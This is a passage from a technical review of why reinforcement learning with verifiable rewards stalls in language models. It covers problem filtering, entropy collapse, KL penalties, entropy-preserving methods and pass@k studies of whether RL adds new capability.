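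*POPE* (2026) describes the same pattern as a feedback loop in which the model sharpens on easy problems and stops learning hard ones. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that training can even lower the success rate on problems that were unlikely to be solved at the start, and attributes this to the policy learning only from its own samples. Zero advantage can't explain that drop by itself, because it produces no update from the hard problem. The drop has to come from updates made on other problems.

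The formula also doesn't explain every hard problem that fails to improve. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, identified hard problems that stayed unlearned even though some rollouts were correct, and suggested that the model represents them poorly. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) retested the claim and found that these problems do improve, at about a third of the rate of the learnable ones. It also found that the set of "unlearnable" problems depended heavily on how it was constructed. Part of the original evidence came from comparing gradients, which are estimated from fewer correct rollouts on hard problems. A real difference remained after correcting for this, and nobody has yet explained it. "Slow to learn" seems a fairer description than "unlearnable", but slow learning can produce much the same plateau over a fixed budget.

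### How many problems are out of reach

A model can fail every sampled attempt at a problem it is able to solve. If its chance of success per attempt is p = 0.09, it will fail 32 attempts in a row about 5% of the time, so labeling problems based on 32 attempts will mark some learnable ones as impossible.

The length limit also affects how many problems a model can solve. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) raised the limit for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b from 16,000 tokens to 64,000, and the share of hard problems fell from 33.1% to 10.6% with the same policy and problems. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, the starting model solved 24% of the hard training set within 64 samples under the standard limit and 44% with a limit of 16,000 tokens. This may partly explain why longer answers raised the fitted ceiling in the ScaleRL runs, since each problem that goes from never solved to sometimes solved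 starts to produce groups with mixed rewards. Khatri and colleagues did not measure the share of hard problems, so the link is a guess.

Difficulty also depends on the model. *MagicBeanStalk* tested gpt-oss-120b on 15,470 problems that GPT-5-nano did not always solve, and 32.3% of them moved between the categories of never, sometimes and always solved. A problem set chosen for one policy can therefore be a poor fit for another. By the same reasoning, it can become a poor fit for the same policy after a few thousand training steps.

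### Dropping and retiring problems

When computing the loss, ScaleRL leaves out of the batch any zero-variance problem, meaning one whose sampled answers all get the same reward. It also permanently drops any problem whose pass rate reaches 0.9.

The first filter matters because zero-variance problems still count in the average, even though they add nothing to the gradient. If only five problems out of 48 have a non-zero advantage, averaging over all 48 makes the gradient about a tenth as large as averaging over the five. (AdamW, the optimiser in these runs, rescales its steps and should offset some of this.) Dropping the zero-variance problems restores the size of the gradient but leaves fewer rollouts in the batch. The original DAPO recipe instead draws more problems until the batch is full. Khatri and colleagues imitated this in their comparison by starting with 1,280 rollouts. More than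 768 remained after the filter, so fewer than 40% of the original rollouts belonged to zero-variance problems.

The second filter removes problems that could still give a signal. At p = 0.9, a group of 16 answers contains both correct and incorrect ones 81% of the time, but typically only one or two are incorrect, and the policy can improve little on the problem. Retiring such problems moves compute to those where it can improve more.

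Each filter raised the fitted ceiling when added on its own to an earlier version of the recipe. The evidence is thin, though, because these early comparisons generally ran for only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and the ceiling stayed within the 0.02 margin of error when Khatri and colleagues removed the zero-variance filter from the finished recipe. For that later test, they list no variant that brings retired problems back. Their summary puts the choice of problems among the settings that mainly affect speed. The safest reading is that filtering gets a run to its plateau sooner and may raise the plateau in a weaker recipe.

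Some developers filter problems before RL begins. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code* describes how the research institute Ai2 did this for its open model Olmo 3. Ai2 sampled eight answers to each problem and discarded the problem if six or more earned full reward. It kept problems with no successes in the hope that the model would learn to solve them later. Eight samples give only a rough estimate of p, so a problem with p = 0.5 still has a 14% chance of being removed. A single filter at the start also can't remove problems that the policy masters during training.

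### Repeated passes and new problems

RL runs usually go through the same problems many times. If the largest ScaleRL run kept to 16 rollouts per problem, each step used 128 problems, and its 7,400 steps amount to about 18 passes over the 52,000 training problems. Hard problems are repeated more often than that, because the run drops easy ones during training. Tan and colleagues found no significant harm from 25 passes in their tests, so 18 would be within that range, although Khatri and colleagues report no test for memorising.

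Memorising is possible because the verifier checks only the final answer. Over many passes, the policy can learn to produce the right number for a particular problem by a method that works on no other problem. Training reward then rises while the held-out score does not. The problem becomes zero-variance like any other mastered problem, so training on it no longer pushes the policy toward a better method. *What Outcome RL Buys* found that even ordinary learning can be this narrow. Once the policy had sampled a success on a hard problem, training made success more frequent only on that problem.

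New training material can restart a stalled run. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems* (2026) trains a model on problems it nearly always solves by making it continue from the opening of a failed answer, so that it has to recover from the mistake. With a fixed set of these openings, performance rose and then plateaued. It rose again when the researchers collected new failures from the improved model. The problems hadn't changed and training continued from the same model, so neither had caused the first plateau.

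For problems at the other extreme, hints raise the chance of a success. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, the policy first tries K times alone and, if every attempt fails, makes K_g further attempts with guidance, each succeeding with probability s. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K (1 − s)^K_g.

With p = 0.001, s = 0.3, and eight attempts with the hint and eight without, this comes to 0.94, compared with 0.016 for 16 attempts without the hint. The policy still has to learn to solve the problem without the hint, which the formula doesn't account for.

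Adding easier problems can also get training started. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) used a graph-search task that the starting model never solved. Denser rewards, incentives for diversity and better credit assignment all failed, but adding easier examples of the task eventually led the model to solve the original version. The easier examples probably have to be closely related to the hard ones, since *RL Grokking Recipe* warns that loosely related families of problems do not reliably help.

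### Why the score does not fall

The data and the sampling set this plateau, so it moves when the problems, the length limit or the number of attempts changes. Identical rewards don't explain a decline, because they give zero advantage, which doesn't change the policy. If the score falls, something else must be changing the parameters.

One possible cause of falling scores is the KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards the starting model even when every answer gets the same reward. This could in principle undo earlier gains. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained on 190 problems that the starting model had either always solved or always failed in 512 attempts. With no advantage signal, the KL term dominated the updates. Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that the KL term and an entropy bonus made training unstable on their hard set.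 Leaving zero-variance problems out of those two terms reduced the instability, but removing the terms altogether gave better scores.

Training on the remaining mixed groups, where some answers are right and some wrong, can also make a model worse at other problems, because all problems share the same parameters. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) trained models on hard problems alone and found that pass@k improved. But the models gradually forgot how to solve easier problems in MATH-500, a standard test set, and pass@1 fell. A run that permanently drops its easy problems takes a similar risk, because no later update will correct the policy if it starts to fail them.

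## Falling entropy and mode collapse

A group of rollouts can also lose its signal because the policy has stopped varying its answers. Entropy usually falls during RL training, and many researchers consider this a main cause of the plateau. In the extreme case, mode collapse, the policy concentrates on a few answers or solution methods and abandons others that are equally good.

### Why rewarding successes narrows a policy

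Suppose that, on one problem, the policy gives one correct answer with probability 0.6, another correct answer with probability 0.3, and a wrong answer with probability 0.1. An answer here means the whole text, so the two correct answers could use different methods to reach the same number. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the average reward V is 0.9.

A language model computes its probabilities from numbers called logits, using the softmax function:

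π_a = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_b),

where z_a is the logit of answer a and the sum runs over all answers. (In a real model the logits belong to tokens. Giving each answer its own logit keeps the algebra short.) Differentiating V with respect to one logit gives

∂V/∂z_a = π_a (r_a − V).

The bracketed term is the advantage without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The factor π_a appears because training can reinforce an answer only when the policy samples it, and the policy samples common answers more often.

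Gradient ascent moves each logit in proportion to this slope. Leaving out the learning rate, the three logits change at rates of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and 0.1 × (−0.9) = −0.09. The log of the ratio between two softmax probabilities is the difference between their logits, so

d/dt log(π₁/π₂) = (π₁ − π₂)(1 − V) = (0.6 − 0.3)(1 − 0.9) = 0.03.

The more common correct answer becomes more likely relative to the rarer one, although both earn the same reward. The rarer one also loses probability. Its logit rises by 0.03, less than the probability-weighted average of 0.036, and an answer whose logit rises by less than the average becomes less likely.

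The factor 1 − V shrinks as the wrong answer disappears, which slows the drift but does not stop it. At the start, the more common correct answer is twice as likely as the less common one. Under the same equations, it is about four times as likely by the time the policy is right 99% of the time, and about ten times as likely at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes roughly nine times as long as reaching 99%. On a logarithmic compute axis, the narrowing therefore continues at a fairly steady pace long after the score on this problem has flattened.

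Sinha, Elango and Liu prove the general form of this result in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and conclude that collapse is inevitable when training maximises expected reward. Their further claim that collapse does not depend on the optimisation algorithm is too strong. Under the natural policy gradient, a different update rule, each logit changes in proportion to the advantage alone, without the factor π_a, so two equally rewarded answers keep their ratio. Cui, Zhang and colleagues point out in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) that this rule needs slow second-order calculations, which is why developers rarely use it for language models.

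### What a KL penalty should preserve

A KL penalty changes the goal of training to the average reward minus β times KL(π ‖ π₀), where π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where R(y) is the reward for answer y and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula multiplies the starting probability of every correct answer by the same factor, exp(1/β), so the ratio between any two correct answers stays as it was. In the example, 0.6 and 0.3 would end close to 0.67 and 0.33, which is still two to one.

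This need not reduce accuracy much. With β = 0.1, the factor is exp(10), or about 22,026. If the starting model is right 1% of the time, its correct answers carry a weight of 0.01 × 22,026 = 220.3, against 0.99 for the wrong ones. The policy is then right 220.3 / 221.3 = 99.6% of the time. The same β is much more restrictive on a very hard problem. If the starting model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, the best policy under this objective succeeds only 18% of the time, so a fixed penalty can itself limit accuracy.

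In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) derives these formulas for right-or-wrong rewards. He argues that developers should specify a target success rate rather than β, because the same β leads to very different results from different starting models. A target of 90% requires β = 0.23 if the starting model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the starting model with its wrong answers filtered out. This filtered model is the closest to the starting model of all the policies that are always right.

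Entropy falls even in this ideal case. Filtering out the wrong answer in the example lowers it from 0.90 to 0.64 without losing either correct answer. If the rarer correct answer then disappeared too, entropy would fall to zero. An entropy curve shows only the total fall, not how much came from removing wrong answers and how much from losing correct ones.

### Why training misses that optimum

The simplest reason for mode collapse is that many recipes, including ScaleRL, have no KL penalty. Without one, a policy that always repeats one correct answer gets the same average reward as a policy that still produces all of them, so the objective does not stop the policy from drifting towards common answers.

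Dymetman argues that, even in runs with the penalty, the network may be unable to represent the filtered model. Keeping every correct answer in its original proportion requires the network to coordinate its probabilities at every point where the answers branch, whereas repeating one correct answer only requires it to learn one next token at each position. When β is small, a slight advantage in accuracy outweighs the penalty for any distance from the starting model, so training produces a narrow policy that the network can represent rather than a varied one that it can only approximate.

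He demonstrates this on a toy problem small enough to compute exactly. Each answer is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and it is correct if the first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The policy conditions only on the previous token, so it chooses the last token without information about the first. With β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on three sequences, each made of one token repeated. The filtered model would have given about half its probability to the other six correct sequences. With β = 0.1, the policy put 97% on a single sequence.

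Dymetman also saw collapse at small β when the policy could represent the filtered model exactly, so limited capacity does not fully explain it. The pull towards accuracy is strongest early in training and can move the policy into a narrow region before the penalty has much effect. He presents the link between small β and collapse as a qualitative prediction. A large language model is much more flexible than this toy policy, and experiments are needed to measure how far such a model falls short of its own filtered version.

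### The entropy–score law

Cui and colleagues made the strongest case that falling entropy sets the ceiling. For a softmax policy they derive the approximate change in entropy from one update:

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π_a, π_a A_a),

where η is the learning rate, A_a is the advantage of answer a, and Cov is the covariance over answers drawn from the policy. Entropy falls when the answers the policy already favours are also the ones with high advantages. In the example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the covariance is +0.024 and entropy falls. If the answer at 0.1 were the only correct one, every advantage would change sign, the covariance would be −0.024, and entropy would rise at the same rate.

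A pretrained policy is right more often when it is confident, so the first case dominates. Cui and colleagues measured the covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B and found that it stayed positive throughout. It was larger on easy problems than on hard ones, and its curve closely followed the fall in entropy.

Their main experiment covered 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code. These runs had no entropy bonus and no KL penalty, and problems with identical rewards were filtered out. Averaged over the 11 models, 73% of the total fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in score came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%. The two quantities fitted

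R = −a exp(H) + b,

where R is the validation score, H is the entropy, and a and b are constants for a given model and dataset. At zero entropy exp(H) is 1, and the score is b − a, which Cui and colleagues interpret as the ceiling.

With made-up values of a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, a policy with an entropy of 0.69 would score 0.40, and one with an entropy of 0.1 would score 0.49. Reducing the entropy to zero would add only 0.01, bringing the score to its ceiling of 0.50.

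The law gave good short-range forecasts. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted a and b to the first 36 training steps and predicted scores for the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in code. Different RL algorithms produced the same curve for the same model and data, and a and b changed smoothly with model size.

A close fit does not establish that the loss of entropy stops the score from rising. In these runs entropy falls quickly and flattens while the score rises quickly and flattens, and a two-parameter curve can link them even if a third factor drives both. When Cui and colleagues raised entropy, the score went up, whereas the equation, read as a causal claim, predicts that it would drop. They accept that the relationship is not universal, because other teams saw different patterns with other models and training data, and they found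 no relation between the entropy level they imposed and the resulting score. The equation describes runs that nobody interferes with, and b − a is best read as the score at which such a run ends.

### Methods that keep entropy up

Cui and colleagues noticed that a tiny share of tokens accounts for much of the covariance. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance averaged 0.003 across all tokens and 5.65 across the top 0.02%. They used this finding to design two methods. Clip-Cov randomly selects some of the high-covariance tokens, about 2 in every 10,000 tokens in the batch, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov keeps the highest-covariance tokens in the update but penalises changes to their probabilities.

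They compared both with the asymmetric clipping of DAPO, which raises the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit unchanged. Because the ratio multiplies a token's old probability, the original limit leaves rare tokens little room to grow. A token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.50 can reach 0.60. The higher limit raises these maximums to 0.0128 and 0.64, and it applies only to tokens with positive advantages. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

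| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with DAPO's upper limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Once entropy had flattened under plain GRPO, it was more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. With KL-Cov, the larger model improved most on the hardest tests, gaining about 15 points on the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025 but only 0.4 on the easier MATH-500. We would expect this pattern if variety helps mainly on problems that the policy rarely solves. Asymmetric clipping helped early on, but the run later became unstable and its score fell.

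*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found the same effects on entropy by removing one limit at a time on mathematics problems. Entropy rose without the upper limit and fell without the lower one. The lower limit protects variety because it stops training from pushing the probability of rare tokens in wrong answers to zero.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found effects in the same directions. Raising the upper limit to 0.28 made entropy grow instead of collapsing, while loosening the lower limit caused the worst collapse. With the standard limits, more updates per batch of rollouts made entropy fall faster. The training reward improved, but average accuracy on the mathematics tests rose by less than one point and pass@64 fell.

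The traditional remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds α times the entropy to the training objective. The weight α is hard to set. Cui and colleagues found that α = 0.001 had little effect and α = 0.01 made entropy explode. At 0.005 entropy was stable, but the score was no better than in the other runs. A KL penalty towards the starting model also stabilised entropy but lowered the score.

Jujie He and colleagues, who trained the Skywork reasoning models, made the weight of the entropy bonus adaptive. The bonus is active only when entropy is below a chosen threshold, and its weight grows by a fixed amount at every step below the threshold and shrinks at every step above it. Jin and colleagues tested this with the threshold set to the model's entropy before RL. Entropy dropped sharply, recovered, and then fluctuated around that level. The score on AIME 2024 kept improving and passed that of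 the run without a bonus, which had risen fast and flattened early. This is direct evidence against the idea that a policy must lose entropy to become more accurate.

AEnt, which Han Shen proposed in 2025, also adjusts the weight of the entropy bonus automatically. It computes the bonus over a smaller set of tokens, so the model isn't rewarded for spreading probability across thousands of irrelevant ones. Shen reported that AEnt scored higher than the baselines on mathematics benchmarks.

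Sinha and colleagues instead cancel the factor π_a that causes the drift by dividing each reward by the share of rollouts in the group that reached the same outcome. If ten of 16 rollouts give one correct answer and five give another correct answer, their rewards of 1 become 1.6 and 3.2. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, plain GRPO put most of its probability in one region, even with an entropy bonus, while the corrected version covered all four.

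This correction would change nothing in most mathematics training. If the outcome is the final number and only one number is right, every correct rollout gets the same larger reward, and GRPO cancels the increase when it divides by the standard deviation. Preserving several solution methods would require a way to tell which rollouts use the same method.

### Evidence that entropy is a poor guide to the score

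If the entropy–score law held generally, scores would rise as entropy fell on every benchmark. Jin and colleagues, who trained only on mathematics data, calculated the rank correlation between entropy and score, which runs from −1 (scores always higher at lower entropy) to +1. In the table, pass@1 is an average over 64 samples.

| Benchmark | Correlation with pass@1 | Correlation with pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
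| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH-500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

Only pass@1 on code shows the strong negative correlation with entropy that the law implies. On the five mathematics benchmarks, which are closest to the training data, pass@1 has little consistent relation to entropy. Jin and colleagues call all the correlations except the code result relatively weak, but several of those for pass@64 are moderate and positive. Entropy may therefore be a better indicator of coverage than of accuracy on a single attempt. These correlations come from one base model, so they are evidence against a universal law but don't establish a different one.

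Khatri and colleagues' comparison of batch sizes supports the same conclusion. The run with 2,048 rollouts per batch had a higher ceiling than the one with 768, although entropy at each step was nearly the same. According to Cui and colleagues, the model and the data determine the relation between entropy and score. The two runs used the same model and data, so batch size must also matter.

Entropy could still play a role despite this result. A step with the larger batch uses more compute, so at equal GPU-hours that run has taken fewer steps and has more entropy left. One possible reading is that every update reduces variety, and that a larger batch gets more improvement for the same loss of variety because its estimate of what works is less noisy. Khatri and colleagues did not test this, but they found that entropy fell in all their runs, whatever the batch size, answer length or model.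 The ScaleRL runs kept improving on a predictable curve, so falling entropy alone does not indicate a fault.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several of these methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Entropy did not predict the final rankings, which varied with model size and the measure used. Clip-Cov had the best average over five benchmarks at 3 billion parameters, and KL-Cov had the best at 7 billion. On MATH-500, the larger model was most accurate with DAPO when it gave only its most likely answer (77.2%), but KL-Cov had a higher pass@64 than DAPO (94.0% against 92.6%). Another method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, but the 7-billion-parameter model still finished at 71.0%.

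### When collapse gives a plateau, and what a fall requires

Mode collapse causes a plateau when the policy loses variety before it has learned the problems that require it. If a problem requires a method that the policy uses once in 50 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has about a 28% chance of including it. If training on other problems makes the method ten times rarer, that chance falls to about 3%, and most groups on this problem fail completely and give no training signal. The policy still solves the problems it has already learned, but more compute improves it little. Keeping entropy up should raise this kind of plateau, as it did for Cui and colleagues on AIME. It should help little where the policy has no useful alternatives to preserve, or where it can't solve the remaining problems for other reasons.

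Narrowing towards correct answers cannot by itself lower the training score. Under exact gradient ascent, the average reward grows at a rate equal to the sum of the squared slopes, which is never negative. In the three-answer example, this rate is 0.06² + 0.03² + 0.09² = 0.0126. As the policy becomes deterministic, the slopes shrink to zero and the score levels off.

A decline therefore needs a cause that the exact calculation leaves out. The benchmark may use a different measure from training. Pass@k with a large k can drop while pass@1 rises, because it depends on rare answers that training removes. The benchmark problems may also differ from the training problems. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised the probability of the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones and narrowed the gap between them. Later updates can correct a confident mistake on a training problem but not on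 a benchmark problem, so the policy may begin to fail every attempt at a problem it used to solve sometimes. Finally, the reward may be wrong, so that the policy narrows onto bad answers. This is a risk when the reward is the model's own confidence, because it then favours whatever answers the model already tends to give.

Finally, the updates may stop improving the model. Clip-Cov gave good results in Cui and colleagues' experiments, and *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent for which Clip-Cov kept entropy in a slowly falling band, from about 0.73 to 0.64. But in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov scored 60.8% on MATH-500 at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. Its responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because almost every rollout failed,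 most updates contained no difference in reward and no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on, and the score stayed near zero for the rest of the run.

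## Moving probability among answers the model could already give

A policy that loses variety also loses some of the correct answers it started with. Many researchers also argue that RL adds few new ones. In their view, training mostly moves probability towards correct answers that the starting model (the base model) already sometimes produced, so the score stops rising when there is little probability left to move.

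Suppose the base model solves an easier problem with probability 0.5 and a harder one with probability 0.02. After training, those probabilities are 0.95 and 0.

| Attempts per problem, k | Pass@k, base model | Pass@k, trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 0.508 | 0.500 |
| 16 | 0.638 | 0.500 |
| 64 | 0.863 | 0.500 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.500 |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at four attempts. Further training can add only 0.025 to pass@1, bringing it to a ceiling of 0.5, because the model no longer produces any correct answers to the harder problem that could be rewarded. If the run had sampled a few correct answers to that problem early on and reinforced them, the score could have approached 1. The ceiling therefore depends on which of the base model's answers the run happened to reinforce.

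A softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so a model could in principle produce any text, and "could already give" needs a narrower definition. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) counts a correct answer as part of a model's empirical support if its probability is high enough for it to turn up in a realistic number of samples. Even if 8,192 attempts at a problem all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.037% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

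### Evidence from thousands of samples

Yang Yue and colleagues made the claim widely known in April 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Their trained models outscored the base models at small k but fell behind at large k. *DeepSeekMath* had described a similar pattern more than a year earlier and suggested that RL makes a model more likely to give correct answers that were already among its leading candidates. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high likelihood to the trained model's answers, but they averaged the likelihood over tokens, which weakens this evidence. A trained model that restated the question or spelled out obvious steps would raise the average even if its key steps were unlikely.

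Wu and colleagues compared seven RL-trained models with the models they were trained from, drawing up to 8,192 answers to each mathematics problem and up to 16,384 on some puzzles. In every comparison, the trained model lost more solutions than it gained. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and its base model had 2,388 solutions in common, while the base model alone found 175 and the trained model alone found 48. The losses were small, about 7% of the solutions the base model could reach. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model's coverage was 93.3% and a trained ProRL model's was 83.3%, a difference of three problems.

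Cheng, Huang and colleagues found movement in both directions. The table gives their results, in per cent, for Qwen3-14B-Base before and after 200 steps of GRPO on mathematics problems. CodeContests is a set of programming problems, GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and BoxNet is a planning puzzle about moving coloured boxes to their targets.

| Test | Pass@1 | Pass@1024 | Base model overtakes at |
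|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 64 to 256 attempts |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 256 to 1,024 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | no crossover |
| CodeContests | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 | no crossover |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7 → 46.0 | 100 → 97.5 | 4 to 16 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | no crossover |

Some of these crossovers are weak evidence about reasoning because a model can reach the right answer by guessing. GPQA questions have four options, so a model guessing at random would get 99% of them right at least once in 16 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guesser would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. On AIME 2024, the trained model failed to solve two problems that the base model had solved, one three times and the other once in 1,024 attempts, which is no better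 than guessing. On AIME 2025, the trained model solved two problems that the base model had not, one 24 times and the other once. Cheng, Huang and colleagues calculate that chance could easily explain either change (p = 0.5).

Other changes are too large to be luck. The same team trained Qwen on mathematics and code together, which raised pass@1 on CodeContests to 31.6% but reduced the number of problems solved at least once from 238 to 228 out of 377. One of the lost problems asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts and the trained model in none, because every program it wrote exceeded the time limit. The trained model also solved a problem that the base model had failed every time, about switching on lamps, in 74 of 1,024 attempts.

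Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model, showed the reverse of the usual pattern on BoxNet. Mathematics training lowered its pass@1 from 9.1% to 7.3% but raised coverage from 16 to 30 of the 100 puzzles. The trained model gave 2,819 fewer correct answers on the puzzles the base model could already solve, but gave 1,011 correct answers on 14 new ones. On one of the new puzzles, successes rose from 0 to 749 in 1,024 attempts. The base model may have had some chance of solving that puzzle, but too small a chance to show up in that many attempts.

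### Swapping tokens between the two models

Pass@k compares whole answers. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, looked for the individual tokens at which the base and trained models part ways. They gave both models the same partly written answer and compared their probabilities for the next token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This takes the average M of the two distributions and computes

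JS = ½ KL(base ‖ M) + ½ KL(trained ‖ M),

which is 0 if the models agree and log 2, or 0.69, if they have no likely token in common. They studied two RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B, one trained with DAPO and the other, SimpleRL, with GRPO. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL.

They then tested whether the remaining positions mattered. In one test, the base model wrote the answer, but the trained model supplied the next token wherever the divergence passed a threshold. In the other, the trained model wrote the answer and the base model supplied the tokens at those positions. The table shows the results on AIME 2024, counting only swaps that changed the token.

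| Trained version | Source of inserted tokens | Tokens changed per answer | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Trained model | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Trained model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Swapping a few dozen tokens was enough to produce or erase the whole gain from SimpleRL. The score changed gradually with the number of swaps, so the gain did not depend on one decisive token. Where the trained and base models diverged, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's most likely tokens there had a base probability below 0.01. Meng and colleagues suspect that promoting such unlikely tokens matters more than its rarity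 suggests, because it was more common in the stronger model.

This is good evidence that RL redistributes probability at the level of tokens. It does not follow that the base model could have found the same answers by itself. The trained model picked the inserted tokens, and a long series of plausible choices can be extremely unlikely as a whole. If the base model gives each of 38 particular tokens a probability of 0.3, it will choose all 38 about once in 10²⁰ attempts. (Many other texts also lead to a right answer, which is why it still scores 8%.)

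For the same reason, redistribution can produce large gains. If a task needs 20 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each one right half the time, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. If RL raises the probability of getting each step right to 0.99, the model succeeds 82% of the time. Sampling the base model would have suggested that it lacked the ability, although it could do every step. The gains still end once each step is close to certain, but at a much higher score than the base model's pass@1024 would imply.

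### Fewer routes, and a condition for forgetting

Variety can also be measured by method of solution, a level between individual tokens and whole answers. Cheng, Huang and colleagues drew 16 answers from the base Qwen model and 16 from its mathematics-trained version for each of 240 questions. A language model described the method behind each answer and grouped answers that used the same one, without knowing which model had written them, and a second language model checked the results. The average number of distinct methods, which they call routes, fell from 3.24 per question to 2.66, a drop of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.78). The largest falls were on programming questions. On one, the base model used three routes, while the trained model used binary search in all 16 answers. Wu and colleagues found that final answers became less varied even when the trained model was more uncertain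 about individual tokens.

In 487 of its 3,840 answers (12.7%), the trained model used a route that did not appear among the 16 base answers. These routes may not be new, because a route that the base model takes 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being missing from 16 samples. The 12.7% is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how often training introduced a route that the base model never uses.

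Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain why training keeps some strategies and drops others by analysing the simplified policy behind their scaling result, which picks a strategy and then carries it out. Whether a strategy survives on a given problem depends on the training problems that the network represents in a similar way. Each strategy's score is the sum of the given problem's similarities to the training problems that the strategy solves. In the limit of long training with a very weak KL penalty, only the strategies with the highest score survive. If none of them can solve the given problem, the policy loses the ability to solve it.

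For example, a target problem might have a similarity of 0.6 to training problem A and 0.3 to training problem B. Comparing every pair of numbers solves both A and B, for a total of 0.9, while sorting the list first solves only A, for a total of 0.6. Training therefore keeps the pairwise method. If the target problem has 100,000 numbers, that method needs about five billion comparisons and runs out of time, so the policy fails a problem it used to solve by sorting. The lost CodeContests problem fits this description, but Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer this explanation as an interpretation and did not derive it from measured similarities.

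The same analysis gives an exact limit on how far redistribution can raise the success rate, because the surviving strategies keep their original proportions. Suppose they had a combined probability of 0.5 in the base model, of which 0.3 belonged to strategies that solve the problem. If the policy carries out a suitable strategy without error, its final success rate is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, and more compute doesn't change it. The result assumes that training leaves the network's internal representation of problems fixed and that training problems have nothing in common. Real networks violate both assumptions, so the condition explains how forgetting can happen but can't yet predict which problems a model will forget.

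It also explains why coverage can rise or fall. Pass@N is most sensitive to problems with a success rate of around 1/N, which N attempts will solve about 63% of the time. Suppose N is 1,024, training removes every working strategy for 10% of the problems, and the base model's success rate was below 0.36% on at most 2.5% of all the problems. A theorem in the paper then guarantees that coverage falls by more than five points. Coverage rises if training lifts the success rates of many problems from far below 1/N to well above it. BoxNet had many problems with such low initial rates, since the base Qwen model solved only 34% of the puzzles in 1,024 attempts.

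### What can still move a nearly optimal policy

If the grading is correct, a problem that the policy always solves no longer changes the policy. If one rollout in 16 then fails, that rollout gets an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others gets +0.26, which pushes the policy back towards success. Accurate rewards therefore tend to keep the policy solving problems it has mastered. Apart from small optimiser effects, such as momentum from earlier steps, further drift has four possible sources.

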